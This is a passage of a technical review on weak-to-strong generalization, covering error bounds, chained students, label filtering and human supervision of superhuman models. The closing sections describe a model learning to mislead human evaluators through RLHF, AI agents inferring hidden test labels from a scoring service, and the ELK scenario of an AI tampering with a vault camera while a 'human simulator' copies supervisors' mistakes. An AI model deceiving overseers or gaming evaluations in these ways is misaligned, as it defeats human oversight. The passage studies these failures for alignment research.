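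A more general theorem in the paper does not need random features. Suppose the target lies in the student's strong directions, these are much stronger than its other directions, and at least a share κ of the teacher's error lies in the weak ones. Then a student that stops training at the right time has an error of at most about (1 − κ)*L*. Measuring κ for a real teacher requires true labels to locate its errors.

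### The lower bound

The bound applies to models that are "shrinkage-optimal". This means that multiplying the model's output by any constant between 0 and 1 would not bring it closer to the labels it trained on, on average over all inputs. If the teacher is shrinkage-optimal for the true labels and the student is shrinkage-optimal for the weak ones, then

student error ≥ (√(1 + 3*L*) − √(1 − *L*))² / 4 ≥ ¾*L*²

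Many training methods produce shrinkage-optimal models:

- fitting a linear layer on any fixed features by least squares;
- finding the best fit in any convex hypothesis class that contains the zero function;
- adding a convex penalty that is smallest at zero, such as a ridge penalty;
- running gradient descent on a linear layer from zero, in very small steps, and stopping at any time.

The student's features can come from pretraining and can suit the task much better than the teacher's. Good features help the student get close to the bound but not below it.

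The proof uses the same picture of functions as points that gave the misfit theorem:

1. If a model *S* trained on labels *T* is shrinkage-optimal, the angle at *S* between zero and *T* is at least 90 degrees. All points with this property lie in a ball whose diameter runs from zero to *T*.
2. The teacher therefore lies in the ball between zero and the target, and the student lies in the ball between zero and the teacher.
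3. The case most favourable to the student is a teacher on the surface of its ball, where the squared length of the teacher's output is 1 − *L*. The centre of the student's ball is then ½√(1 + 3*L*) away from the target, and its radius is ½√(1 − *L*).
4. The student can't be closer to the target than the difference between these two numbers. Squaring the difference gives the bound.

| Teacher's error | Error after dropping the perpendicular part | Lower bound |
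|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000099 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0092 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

The bound allows a student to improve a hundredfold on a good teacher, but only by about a tenth on one that has learned almost nothing. The simpler form of the bound, ¾*L*², is too loose to show this limit for poor teachers, since it would allow an error as low as 0.74 in the last row.

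The bound is slightly lower than the middle column because a student can do better by keeping a little of the teacher's error if that lets it keep more of the signal. Suppose the target is (1, 0) and the teacher is (0.5, 0.5). A student that drops the second coordinate ends up at (0.5, 0), with an error of 0.25. A student whose only feature points along (0.97, 0.23) ends up at about (0.59, 0.14), with an error of 0.19. For any such teacher, a student with a suitable single feature reaches the bound, so no one can tighten it without assuming more about the student's features.

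### Students and teachers outside the bound

The student in the early-stopping example violated the bound, which would have required its error to be at least 0.0075. The teacher's coefficients were 1 and 0.3, while the target's were 1 and 0. Shrinking the teacher's output by 8% would have made it more accurate, so the teacher was not shrinkage-optimal.

Medvedev and colleagues name a more important exception, in which the student starts from pretrained output weights instead of zero, or is penalized for moving away from them. If the pretrained model already has an error of 0.01 on the task, the student can keep its error at that level however bad its teacher is. The bound also doesn't cover Moniri and Hassani's student, because training changes its features, which already contain the hard part of the task. It doesn't cover full fine-tuning of a language model either.

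The bound also does not apply to a student that chooses among tasks it already knows, rather than learning a new one from weak labels. In the latent-concept example, the teacher's error was 0.40, and the bound would have required a student error of at least 0.13, but the closest mixture of concepts had an error of 0.02. The weights of a mixture must add up to 1, so the student's class does not contain the zero function, as the bound requires. The teacher was also not shrinkage-optimal.

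### Where the gain reaches the square, and where it doesn't

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, by Oliveira and Paquette (2026), closes most of the gap between the exponents 1.49 and 2 for ReLU networks. They derive formulas for both models' errors in high dimensions, which imply that the student's error is never below *L*². If the target is a polynomial component of a single degree *q*, the student's error is a constant times *L*² with the right stopping time. The teacher needs more than *d*^*q* units. For a quadratic in 32 dimensions, that is about 1,000 instead of a million. Like the exponent of 1.49, the result for ReLU networks assumes that the features behave like normally distributed ones. Simulations in 8 to 28 dimensions agreed closely with the formulas.

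The stopping time decides how much of this gain the student gets. With a target of degree 2 and a teacher with *d*⁸ units, the teacher's error is about *d*^(−6). Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the student's error is:

| Student stops after learning degree | Student's error | As a power of the teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 | Task not learned |
| 2 or 4 | *d*^(−12) | 2 |
| 6 | *d*^(−10) | 5/3 |
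| 8 or higher | *d*^(−6) | 1 (no such gain) |

The student may exceed the target's degree considerably without losing anything, because most of the teacher's errors are in degrees near the highest the teacher can represent.

Targets with several components are harder. Oliveira and Paquette give two examples in which most of the target has degree 2 and a small part has degree 4.

In one example, a small degree-4 part makes up about 1/*d* of the target, and the teacher has *d*³ units, too few to learn that part. The teacher's error is about 1/*d*, nearly all of it from that part. No stopping time brings the student's error below the teacher's by more than a constant factor. A very accurate teacher can therefore leave its student little to gain if its remaining error comes from a part of the target it cannot learn.

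In the other example, the teacher has *d*⁵ units and can learn both parts, and the small part's share is about *d*^(−5). By the time the student has learned the small part, it has also copied the teacher's degree-4 errors. The best compromise between missing the small part and copying those errors leaves the student with an error of about *d*^(−5), when the teacher's is *d*^(−3). In 100 dimensions, leaving out constants, the teacher's error would be one in a million and the student's one in 10 billion. A quadratic gain would reduce the student's error to one in a trillion.

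### How fast errors fall with more data

A scaling law describes how error falls as the amount of data grows, usually as a constant times *n*^(−*g*) for *n* labels. Halving the error takes four times as many labels when *g* = ½ and twice as many when *g* = 1. Reducing the constant saves the same proportion of labels at every scale, while raising *g* saves a proportion that gets larger as the scale grows.

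*High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (Ildiz, Gozeten et al., 2024) proves that training a student on *n* labels from a teacher instead of *n* true labels can reduce the constant in the scaling law for the student's error but cannot raise the exponent. The student is a linear model trained by minimum-norm fitting, and the teacher can be any linear function, even one designed with full knowledge of the task.

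When the student has more features than labels, it learns better from the best teacher's labels than from the true labels. Minimum-norm fitting makes the student underestimate the weight of every feature, especially the weak ones. The best teacher compensates by overweighting the strong features and underweighting the weak ones. Just omitting the weakest features also helps, so a teacher with fewer features can provide better labels than the true ones. When the student has more labels than features, it no longer underestimates any weights, and no teacher's labels are better than the true ones.

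The student's error falls with the same exponent whether it trains on true labels or on the best teacher's labels. For example, when the strength of the *i*-th direction falls as *i*^(−2) and its contribution to the target falls as *i*^(−1.5), the error falls as *n*^(−½) in both cases. In practice, teachers are not designed for their students. In an image-classification test, a ResNet-50 student outperformed all three small networks that taught it, but never did as well as it did with true labels.

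*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that a student can have a better exponent than its teacher. They use random-feature networks with a ridge penalty and train the teacher on *n* noisy true labels.

An example with very wide networks shows how this works. Suppose that the teacher's penalty lets it fit its *m* strongest directions. Noise in the labels contributes an error of about *m*/*n*, because each fitted direction picks up some. The part of the target that lies in the remaining directions contributes, say, *m*^(−2). The best choice is *m* = *n*^(1/3), which makes both contributions equal to *n*^(−2/3). With a million true labels and constant factors left out:

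| | Directions fitted | Error | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-tuned teacher | 100 | 0.0001 | 2/3 |
| Teacher with too small a penalty | 63,000 | 0.063 | 1/5 |
| Well-tuned student of the second teacher | 100 | 0.0001 | 2/3 |

The second teacher has fitted far too much noise. Its student uses a larger penalty, keeps only the 100 strongest directions of the weak labels, and so recovers the exponent the teacher should have had. The student needs at least about 63,000 weak labels to do this.

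But no student has a better exponent than a well-tuned teacher. The key assumption is therefore that the teacher's settings are wrong and the student's are right. In Ildiz and colleagues' analysis, the student has no such mistake to correct, because they use the same fitting rule for true and weak labels and assume that label noise shrinks as *n* grows. They also compare the student with a model trained on true labels, whereas Wu, Chen and colleagues compare it with its teacher. Neither paper shows that training on weak labels can beat the best exponent achievable with true labels.

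Wu, Chen and colleagues find a second kind of improvement when the teacher's error is mostly bias. It can occur even without noise in the teacher's labels, but it requires the student to have more features than the teacher and the target to be smooth enough. It disappears when both networks are very wide, or when the student has unlimited weak labels.

### A noisy teacher and the lower bound

If the teacher's penalty is far too small, the student's error can go to zero while the teacher's never falls. This is consistent with the lower bound because, again, the teacher is not shrinkage-optimal. It fits the noise in its training labels, so its output is too large.

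In the single-coefficient example of ridge penalties, noise gave the teacher an error of 0.25, and shrinking its output reduced that to 0.20. A student that filters out such noise entirely has an error of 0, below the bound's minimum of 0.05. In the model of Medvedev and colleagues, the teacher trains on unlimited clean labels, so any perpendicular error comes with a shortfall along the target, and the student can't repair that shortfall. A noisy teacher may have no shortfall.

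This helps when the teacher's errors come mostly from noisy training labels and the noise lies in directions the student can filter out. The bound matters more when the teacher lacks the right features.

### A near-perfect student of a teacher near chance

Unlike classification error, squared error depends on the scale of a model's output. Suppose the right answers are +1 and −1, and a model outputs 0.01 times the right answer. It classifies every input correctly, yet its squared error is 0.99² ≈ 0.98, barely better than the error of 1 it would get by always answering 0.

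For this reason, the bound does not conflict with the theorem of Wu and Sahai, in which the teacher's accuracy tends to 50% and the student's can tend to 100%. Consider a teacher that outputs 0.01 times the right answer plus normally distributed noise with a variance of 0.0099:

| | Squared error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.99 | 54% |
| Student that removes the noise | 0.98 | 100% |
| Lower bound on the student's squared error | 0.90 | – |

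The student satisfies the bound and is still a perfect classifier. Multiplying its output by 100 would also bring its squared error to zero, but training on the weak labels would never do that, because the scaling would move the student away from its teacher.

Wu and Sahai's student also fits a limited number of weak labels exactly, whereas shrinkage optimality concerns the average over all inputs. A teacher that passes on only its yes-or-no decisions isn't shrinkage-optimal either. At 54% accuracy, labels of +1 and −1 have a squared error of 1.84, so always answering 0 would give a lower error.

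Medvedev and colleagues conclude that a strong student cannot "boost" a teacher that is only slightly better than chance. This conclusion is correct for squared error under their conditions, but it implies little about accuracy. To classify well, the student in the example still has to separate a signal from noise with 99 times the signal's variance, which it can do only if the two lie in directions it learns at different speeds.

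### Repeated rounds

If one student can outperform its teacher, it could in turn teach a larger student, and so on. Squaring the error each time would take it from 0.1 to 0.01, then to 0.0001. Medvedev and colleagues rule this out for chains of shrinkage-optimal students. However many rounds there are, and whatever features each student has,

final error ≥ (1 − √(1 − *L*))² ≥ ¼*L*²

where *L* is the error of the first teacher. The reason is that a shrinkage-optimal student's output is never larger, in mean square, than the labels it trained on. A teacher that underestimates the target starts the chain with too small an output, and no later student makes it larger.

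| First teacher's error | Lower bound, one student | Lower bound, any number of students |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000099 | 0.000025 |
| 0.1 | 0.0092 | 0.0026 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.086 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

With a good first teacher, the bounds allow at most a fourfold improvement over the best single student. A chain of students could achieve some of it. Take the teacher at (0.5, 0.5) and the target at (1, 0) again, so that the teacher's output points 45 degrees away from the target. A single student that turns all the way ends up at (0.5, 0), with an error of 0.25. Two students that each turn half the way reduce the error to 0.16, and ten students reduce it to 0.10, because several small turns shorten the output less than one large turn. But each student needs a feature that points the right way, and choosing those features requires knowing the target. In the random-feature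 model, the first student already removes nearly all of the perpendicular error, so further rounds can improve little.

Experiments with chains of models have had mixed results. Burns and colleagues used three rounds on chess puzzles, the task where a large gap between teacher and student had done the most harm. With intermediate models, accuracy kept rising as the final student grew.

*Trust Functions* (2026) tests longer chains on strategy games, starting from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. A 14-billion-parameter student scored 38.1 when it learned directly from the smallest model and 39.1 at the end of a chain without filtering. When each round used a learned filter to select which weak labels to trust, the student scored 48.2, so most of the improvement came from the filter rather than from repetition. The filter changes the labels, so the bound for chains does not cover it.

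Work on self-distillation, in which a model repeatedly learns from its own predictions, gives more optimistic results. *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (Pareek, Du and Oh, 2024) proves that in linear regression, many rounds can reduce the error, relative to one round, by a factor as large as the number of input dimensions. On real regression tasks, repeated self-distillation reduced the error by up to 47%. *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (2026) proves that extra rounds never increase the error if one mixes the labels optimally each time.

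These results do not carry over to a chain of students in which only the first teacher was trained on true labels. In the form of self-distillation that *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators* (2026) analyses, for example, every round trains on the original data again and uses the previous model only as an additional source. The true labels can then correct an output that has become too small. The students in the chain have no true labels to make this correction.

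## Recognising systematic errors that the student copies

The learned filter helped the chain of chess students by discarding labels that were probably wrong. Filtering matters most when the teacher's errors are systematic, meaning they follow a pattern the student can learn, because extra labels do not average such errors out.

### Counting copied mistakes

Burns and colleagues measured agreement, the share of test questions on which the student and teacher give the same answer. In a yes-or-no task, let *t* be the teacher's accuracy, *g* the agreement and *k* the share of questions that both get wrong. Both are right on *g* − *k* of the questions, and the student corrects the teacher on (1 − *t*) − *k*. Adding the two gives

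student accuracy = *g* + (1 − *t*) − 2*k*

Suppose the teacher is right on 60% of questions and the student agrees with it on 75%. They can both be right on at most 60%, so the student must have copied the teacher's mistakes on at least 15%. The student's accuracy is 85% if it copied only that minimum and 35% if it copied all of the teacher's mistakes.

The formula also implies that a student whose accuracy is higher than its agreement with the teacher has corrected more than half of the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues saw this in a few settings where the confidence term worked best. The term reduced agreement mainly on questions the teacher got wrong.

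Larger students' tendency to copy fewer mistakes also held for cross-entropy. But the mistakes came from small language models, and the fine-tuning data was limited. Burns and colleagues suspected that large pretrained models have trouble fitting such errors, so they also constructed easier ones.

### Artificial errors

In one experiment, the student was a linear classifier on the features that a mid-sized model computed from science exam questions. Each teacher was a linear classifier restricted to the first *k* of those features, so the student could represent it exactly. The teachers trained on 10,000 true labels and then labelled another 13,000 examples. Burns and colleagues compared three kinds of weak label:

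| Weak labels | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The restricted teacher's own | Little better than the teacher's |
| True labels with random flips, equally accurate | Well above that of the labels |
| Those of a teacher with 300 features, plus random flips | Close to that teacher's accuracy before the flips |

In the third case, the student removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones. The linear theories predict this for a teacher whose errors lie within the student's representation.

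In a second experiment, Burns and colleagues used full fine-tuning on several language datasets. They started from the true labels and flipped as many as the weak model got wrong. They flipped labels at random, on the longest or shortest prompts, or on the examples where the ceiling model was least confident or most confidently correct. Every set of labels was equally accurate, but the share of the performance gap recovered varied widely. Students learned the longest-prompt errors much faster than they learned a real weak model's errors. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout training.

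The most extreme test added "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect" to every prompt, depending on the weak label. A student could match its teacher perfectly by repeating this hint. Plain training recovered an average of 0.002 of the gap, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence term, the average fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although a few tasks still showed a real gain. The term reinforces the student's own answers, which probably helps little once the student is copying the hint.

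These results make the finding about larger students less reassuring, because a more capable student might also be better at imitation.

### Spurious correlations

Photographs usually show cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier may learn to rely on the background. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) analyse how a student inherits this kind of error. Their examples fall into a majority group, such as cows in pastures, and a minority group, such as cows in deserts. The minority's share may differ between the teacher's labelled data, the student's unlabelled data and the test data.

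Both models fit a linear layer by least squares. Their features contain the core information (the animal) and also products of the core information with background features, of which the teacher has at least as many as the student. Suppose that the student has plenty of weak labels and that the two models' background features are unrelated. In units that depend on the label noise and the number of true labels, the theorems then reduce to

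teacher error = 1 + *b* + *M* × (test share − labelled share)²

student error = 1 + *M* × (unlabelled share − labelled share)²

Here *b* is the number of background features the teacher uses, and *M* is the squared distance between the groups in those features, relative to the variation within a group. With *b* = 2, *M* = 50 and a test set split evenly between the groups, the errors are:

| Minority share, labelled | Minority share, unlabelled | Teacher error | Student error | Gain |
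|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 3.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 40% | 10% | 3.5 | 5.5 | −2.0 |
| 5% | 5% | 13.1 | 1.0 | 12.1 |
| 5% | 50% | 13.1 | 11.1 | 2.0 |

In the second row, the student is worse than its teacher even with unlimited weak labels. For these shares, this happens whenever *M* exceeds 12.5*b*. More surprisingly, the last two rows show that balancing the unlabelled data removes most of the gain when the teacher learned from unbalanced data.

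Part of the teacher's error depends on the background. Over the mix of backgrounds the teacher trained on, this part averages to zero for any given animal, so a student trained on the same mix cannot learn it unless it uses the teacher's background features. Over a different mix, the average is no longer zero, so the student associates the remainder with the animal itself and repeats the error on every background. If the two models share background features, the gain is smaller and the best unlabelled share can be different.

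In this model, a teacher with unlimited true labels would make no errors. The theorem therefore describes how a change in the mix of groups lets a student learn errors that began as label noise. It doesn't cover a teacher that can't tell the animal from the background.

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on four image datasets, whose original minority shares ranged from 0 to 5%. They drew teacher-student pairs from five pretrained networks and trained only the final layer. If the teacher had learned from balanced data, the student gained more as the unlabelled data became more balanced. With a teacher trained on the original, unbalanced data, the average gain was positive when the unlabelled data was equally unbalanced, and fell as the unlabelled data became more balanced.

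Their remedy is to train the student as usual, then retrain it on the weak labels of the examples on which it is most confident. The retraining uses the loss (1 − *P*^*q*)/*q*, where *P* is the student's probability for the weak label and *q* is between 0 and 1. Unlike cross-entropy, this loss never exceeds 1/*q*, so a wrong label to which the student gives a very low probability has less influence. The method needs no true labels or information about groups.

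Retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of models, dataset and imbalance. Relative to the plain student's accuracy, the mean improvement ranged from 4.3% to 11.7% across datasets, and was 21% for the worst-off group on a dataset of birds against land or water backgrounds. Selecting confident examples added 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points compared with retraining on all examples, and the modified loss added 0.5 to 3.5 points compared with cross-entropy.

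Selecting confident examples helped partly because fewer of them came from the minority. If the teacher learned from unbalanced data and the unlabelled data are balanced, selection moves the student's training mix closer to the teacher's. The student's accuracy improves, but a practitioner who balanced the data on purpose may not expect selection to partly undo the balancing.

### Teachers on unfamiliar data

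A teacher may also have to label inputs of a kind it never trained on. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) used AlexNet to label photographs altered by 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and frost, then used those labels to train a student classifier on DINO ResNet-50 features. The student recovered 74% of the performance gap on unmodified photographs, but was worse than its teacher on 11 of the 19 corruptions.

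The figure of 11 averages two versions of the experiment. The student did worse than its teacher on 6 corruptions with the original AlexNet, and on 14 with retrained versions of AlexNet's final layer. Most of these losses were below 2 percentage points. In the 6 cases with the original AlexNet, the teacher was right on only 4% to 11% of images, so the student had little correct information to learn from.

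Jeon and colleagues then tested natural shifts, such as new camera locations in wildlife photographs, new hospitals in tissue scans and later years in satellite images. They compared a single teacher with three that differed only in their random starting weights. Accuracy in percent was:

| Data | Teacher | Student, one teacher | Student, average of three | Student, learned weights | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
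| Wildlife | 43.8 | 46.8 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
| Tissue | 66.9 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
| Satellite | 26.2 | 25.7 | 27.5 | 29.5 | 59.7 |
| ImageNet, no shift | 54.9 | 66.8 | 67.1 | 67.9 | 74.5 |

Averaging helped much more under a shift, when the teachers' accuracy also varied more. RAVEN, the method that learns the weights, first trains the student only on examples where all the teachers agree. It then alternates between adjusting the student and adjusting the weight given to each teacher, to reduce the difference between the student's answers and the weighted labels, so teachers that match the student gain weight. The most accurate teacher usually received the highest weight, although RAVEN does not use true labels to set the weights.

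The paper's explanation assumes that the average of the teachers resembles the best one. If most teachers make the same mistake, the student will learn it during the first stage, and the method will then give more weight to teachers that make it. Even the best results on the three shifted datasets are far below the ceiling, so better weighting removed only a small part of the error.

### Choosing which labels to trust

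Another approach is to estimate whether each label is right. The teacher's confidence is one possible measure, though a teacher can be confident in a wrong label. In *Trust Functions*, a 14-billion-parameter student solved 38.1% of chess puzzles after training on randomly chosen weak labels and 37.5% after training on the labels its teacher was most confident in.

The paper instead learns trust from the teacher's internal features:

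1. Have the teacher answer questions with known answers, and mark each response right or wrong.
2. Train a small network to predict the mark from the teacher's last-layer features at the end of its response.
3. Apply the network to the teacher's labels on the new task and keep those with the highest scores.

The method needs true labels for the first step, but these need not come from the new task. They came from a different multiple-choice test for general-knowledge questions, an easier collection of problems for competition mathematics, and other puzzles in the same dataset for chess. The scores became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. Of the labels the filter kept, 98% were right for general knowledge, 95% for chess and 69% for the harder mathematics problems.

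The paper calls a result "near-lossless" if a statistical test finds no significant difference from training on the same number of true labels. By this criterion, filtered weak labels matched or beat true labels in 13 of 20 comparisons and were significantly worse in the other seven. A small test set can fail to reveal a real loss, so a non-significant difference does not show that the results are equal.

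The paper's measure of recovery also starts from the untrained student rather than from the teacher. The last column of this table converts three of its results to the performance gap recovered:

| Student and task | Teacher | Untrained student | Filtered weak labels | True labels | Paper's recovery | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, general knowledge | 52.6 | 79.4 | 87.1 | 87.0 | 101% | 1.00 |
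| Qwen3-14B, chess | 6.9 | 0 | 44.1 | 39.9 | 110% | 1.13 |
| OLMo2-13B, chess | 28.5 | 0 | 41.5 | 54.5 | 76% | 0.50 |

On general knowledge, the untrained student was already far better than its teacher, enough to close 0.78 of the gap. Training on unfiltered labels raised this to 0.97. The paper's measure gives a lower figure here because it excludes what the student could already do. On chess, it gives a higher figure because the untrained student scored zero under the test's conditions and the teacher did not.

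A score above 1 is possible because the comparison with true labels used randomly chosen puzzles rather than those the filter selected. When the researchers kept the filter's selection but replaced the 5% of labels that were wrong according to the dataset, the 14-billion-parameter student scored 43.6% instead of 44.1%. Most of the advantage over the 39.9% for true labels therefore came from the selection of puzzles. The filter favoured easier puzzles, but difficulty alone does not explain the result, because a random selection of equal difficulty gave only 35.9%.

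A preference for easy examples could still be a problem in other settings. When Burns and colleagues trained models on true labels for only easy chess puzzles, the models did no better on the hardest puzzles than before training.

The filter can only detect mistakes that leave a trace in the teacher's features, and only if the trace resembles one in the data with known answers. A systematic error that is absent from those data could receive a high score every time. To guard against this, *Trust Functions* describes a check with a small labelled sample from the new task. If *n* sampled examples pass the filter and a share *r* of them are wrong, then with probability 1 − δ the true error rate among accepted labels is at most

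*r* + √(log(1/δ)/(2*n*))

With 1,000 accepted examples, 5% of them wrong, and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 8.9%. With 100 examples, it is about 17%. The guarantee holds for a threshold fixed in advance, and trying many thresholds on the same sample weakens it.

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, estimate the student's reliability instead of the teacher's. A classifier predicts whether the student already knows the answer to a question. If so, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. The classifier learns from true labels on other datasets.

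With Qwen-14B as the student, the method recovered 15% to 71% of the gap, depending on the teacher and dataset. It recovered the least on reading-comprehension questions labelled by GPT-2, where plain training recovered 4%. On the same questions, the confidence term of Burns and colleagues made the student worse than its teacher, at −11%, so replacing weak labels with the student's own answers is not always safe.

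### The highest recovery figures

Wen and colleagues report a performance gap recovered of 0.97, the highest that a paper from 2025 or 2026 reports directly. Jeon and colleagues reached 0.86 on product reviews, where the whole gap was only 4.4 percentage points, and Lang, Huang and Li reached 0.71. The figures for *Trust Functions*, 1.00 and 1.13, are higher, but they are calculated from its accuracies rather than reported directly.

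True labels guided the search that produced the 0.97. The AI agents had no labels in their working environment, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a service that scored them against the true test labels. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored best. Others changed one answer at a time and inferred the true label from the change in score.

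The researchers also tested two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding tasks, changing only the numerical settings. Both methods worked on mathematics, but only the best one worked on code. The 0.97 result is therefore good evidence that methods much better than plain training exist for these models, but weaker evidence that someone without true labels could have found them.

One of the agents' methods selects labels by keeping the half of the examples that score highest on several criteria, including whether the student's features predict the weak label and whether similar examples share that label. The method recovered 0.75 of the gap. But a systematic error would also satisfy both of these criteria, so the method would presumably do worse if the teacher's mistakes were easier to learn.

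### Signs of copying with and without true labels

Several observations that require no true labels can suggest that a student has copied its teacher's mistakes, but all of them leave something open:

| Observation | What it indicates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement on new inputs | The student's accuracy is close to the teacher's | Whether the teacher is right |
| Agreement rises very quickly in training | The labels follow a simple pattern | Whether the pattern is the task or an error |
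| The student's answers change with an irrelevant detail, such as a hint or extra length | The student relies on that detail | How many answers it makes wrong |
| The mix of groups differs from the teacher's training data | The student may learn group-related errors | Whether the teacher makes such errors |
| Teachers disagree more than on familiar data | Some of them are unreliable here | Which mistakes they share |
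| Training reverses answers the student gave beforehand | The weak labels changed its behaviour | Whether it now makes fewer mistakes |

The most direct of these checks is to change an irrelevant detail, because a correct student's answer should not change with it. In the hint experiment, for example, one could reverse the hint and count how often the student's answer reverses too. But this only tests for patterns that someone already suspects.

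Comparing teachers cannot reveal an error they all share. Li and Cai's argument starts from the fact that each teacher's label is the true value plus that teacher's error. If one adds any function to the true values and subtracts it from every teacher's error, all the labels stay the same. The differences between the teachers' labels therefore contain no information about the error they share.

Knowing how the teacher produces its labels can narrow the possibilities. Suppose the teacher is known to halve the task's coefficient along *u* and ignore *v*. A label of 0.5*u* then implies that the true coefficient along *u* is 1, but the coefficient along *v* could be anything. Li and Cai prove that for teachers such as least-squares or ridge regression with known settings, unlabelled data determine every gain if and only if no student's output extends into directions that all the teachers ignore.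 A student that uses only *u* meets this condition. The labelling rules of real teachers are rarely known this precisely.

Low misfit, which in a yes-or-no task means that the student usually agrees with its teacher, doesn't reveal whether the teacher made many mistakes for the student to correct. Suppose they agree on 98% of new questions. If the teacher is right on 97% of the questions, the student has learned the task, but if the teacher is right on only 60%, the student has copied at least 38 of the teacher's 40 mistakes per 100 questions.

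True labels can separate the two cases, provided they cover questions on which the student and teacher agree. Labels for the disagreements are enough to show whether the student or the teacher is more accurate, but copied mistakes occur only where they agree. If a check of 50 randomly chosen agreements finds no mistakes, the error rate among agreements is below about 6% with 95% confidence. With the 60% teacher, about 19 of the 50 would be wrong.

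## Whether the conditions hold when humans supervise superhuman models

On a task beyond human ability, nobody knows the right answers, so nobody can check a sample of agreements like the 50 in the last example. Anyone applying a guarantee to such a task has to argue indirectly that its conditions hold, using evidence from how people make mistakes and from tasks where the right answers are known.

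Most experiments so far use a small model in place of the human supervisor. Burns and colleagues described two differences that could make such results too optimistic. First, a superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so it could easily learn to imitate its supervisors' mistakes. The large models in the experiments had no comparable training in predicting small models. Second, pretraining data already contain human-level answers to many of the test tasks, such as simple science questions, but a superhuman model may never have seen superhuman answers. It would have acquired its superhuman knowledge another way, perhaps through reinforcement learning, and that knowledge could be harder to elicit.

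### The student can learn the true task

Realizability is more plausible for a superhuman model than for a small student, because the superhuman model has the ability the task requires. Burns and colleagues argue that a model that can write complicated code should also be able to detect whether the code follows the user's instructions.

But the condition concerns the exact function the model is meant to learn from the labels. Whether code does what a user wanted depends on the user as well as the code, and a model could be excellent at programming while representing people's wishes poorly.

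The misfit theorem also assumes a fixed hypothesis class, but fine-tuning the whole model changes its features. On a selection of language datasets, Burns and colleagues trained a linear layer on the strong model's features with true labels and reached 72% accuracy on average, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model, so a linear layer on fixed features could not fully express these tasks. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained a linear layer with true labels, accuracy was 78%. This is encouraging because it shows that weak training improved the features, but the theorem does not account for that improvement.

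Fine-tuning the whole model makes it more likely that the student can learn the task, but also that it can learn the teacher's exact behaviour. The misfit can then fall to zero, which reduces the guaranteed gain to zero as well.

### Wrong labels have correctly labelled neighbours

Some human mistakes come from haste or inattention. A tired reviewer may miss a bug in one program and catch the same bug in a similar one an hour later. The two programs are neighbours with different labels, so if the student predicts the same label for both, one prediction will differ from the reviewer's label.

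By contrast, mistakes that come from a limit of ability can extend to neighbouring examples. In a pilot study reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people with programming experience who were judging code wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. Someone who works this way will miss a bug that appears only with very large numbers, and will miss it in every variant of the program.

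In the main experiment, evaluators had 10 minutes per program, or 3 minutes per question about a long text. The researchers compared their judgements of a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people, or a stand-in for them, would approve. In one version of the question task, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before this training and 65.1% afterwards. Lang and colleagues' correction theorem requires the teacher to be right on more than half of each class, so it could not cover the class of wrong answers after training.

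Paraphrases do not solve this problem, because rewording a question about a million lines of code doesn't make it easier for a person to answer. A neighbour that people can label correctly would have to be a simpler case, which the student might have good reason to treat differently from the original.

### Human errors lie outside the student's representation

A student doesn't learn to copy errors that it can't predict from the input. Many human errors are like this because they depend on the labeller's mood or on who labelled the example, and they average out with enough labels.

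Other errors depend on features that are visible in the input. Wen, Zhong and colleagues cite earlier findings that people tend to approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. A language model represents all three properties. A model trained on most of what people have written probably represents most of the concepts people use when they judge. Under the variance formula of Dong and colleagues, the student would then share nearly all of the teacher's directions and inherit nearly all of the teacher's variance.

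*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the extreme case. An AI system operates the security equipment of a vault containing a diamond. A model predicts what the camera will show after each plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the model must represent the tampering in some form, although the people watching cannot see it.

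The developers therefore train the model to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can label only situations that they understand. Two kinds of student fit those labels:

- A direct translator answers from what the model itself represents about the vault.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video, and gives that answer.

If people label every training example correctly, both students have the same training loss, and their answers differ only when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice. If people make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces them. Friedl and colleagues (2026) have since formalized the problem using causal influence diagrams, which show what influences what and what an agent can observe.

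A calculation shows how quickly mistakes could favour the simulator. Suppose 30% of yes-or-no labels are wrong. If the student follows the hypothesis "the true answer, with random mistakes", it gives a correct label a probability of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.3. Under the hypothesis "what the supervisor would say", every label has a probability of 1. The average label therefore favours the second hypothesis by

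−0.7 × ln 0.7 − 0.3 × ln 0.3 = 0.61 nats

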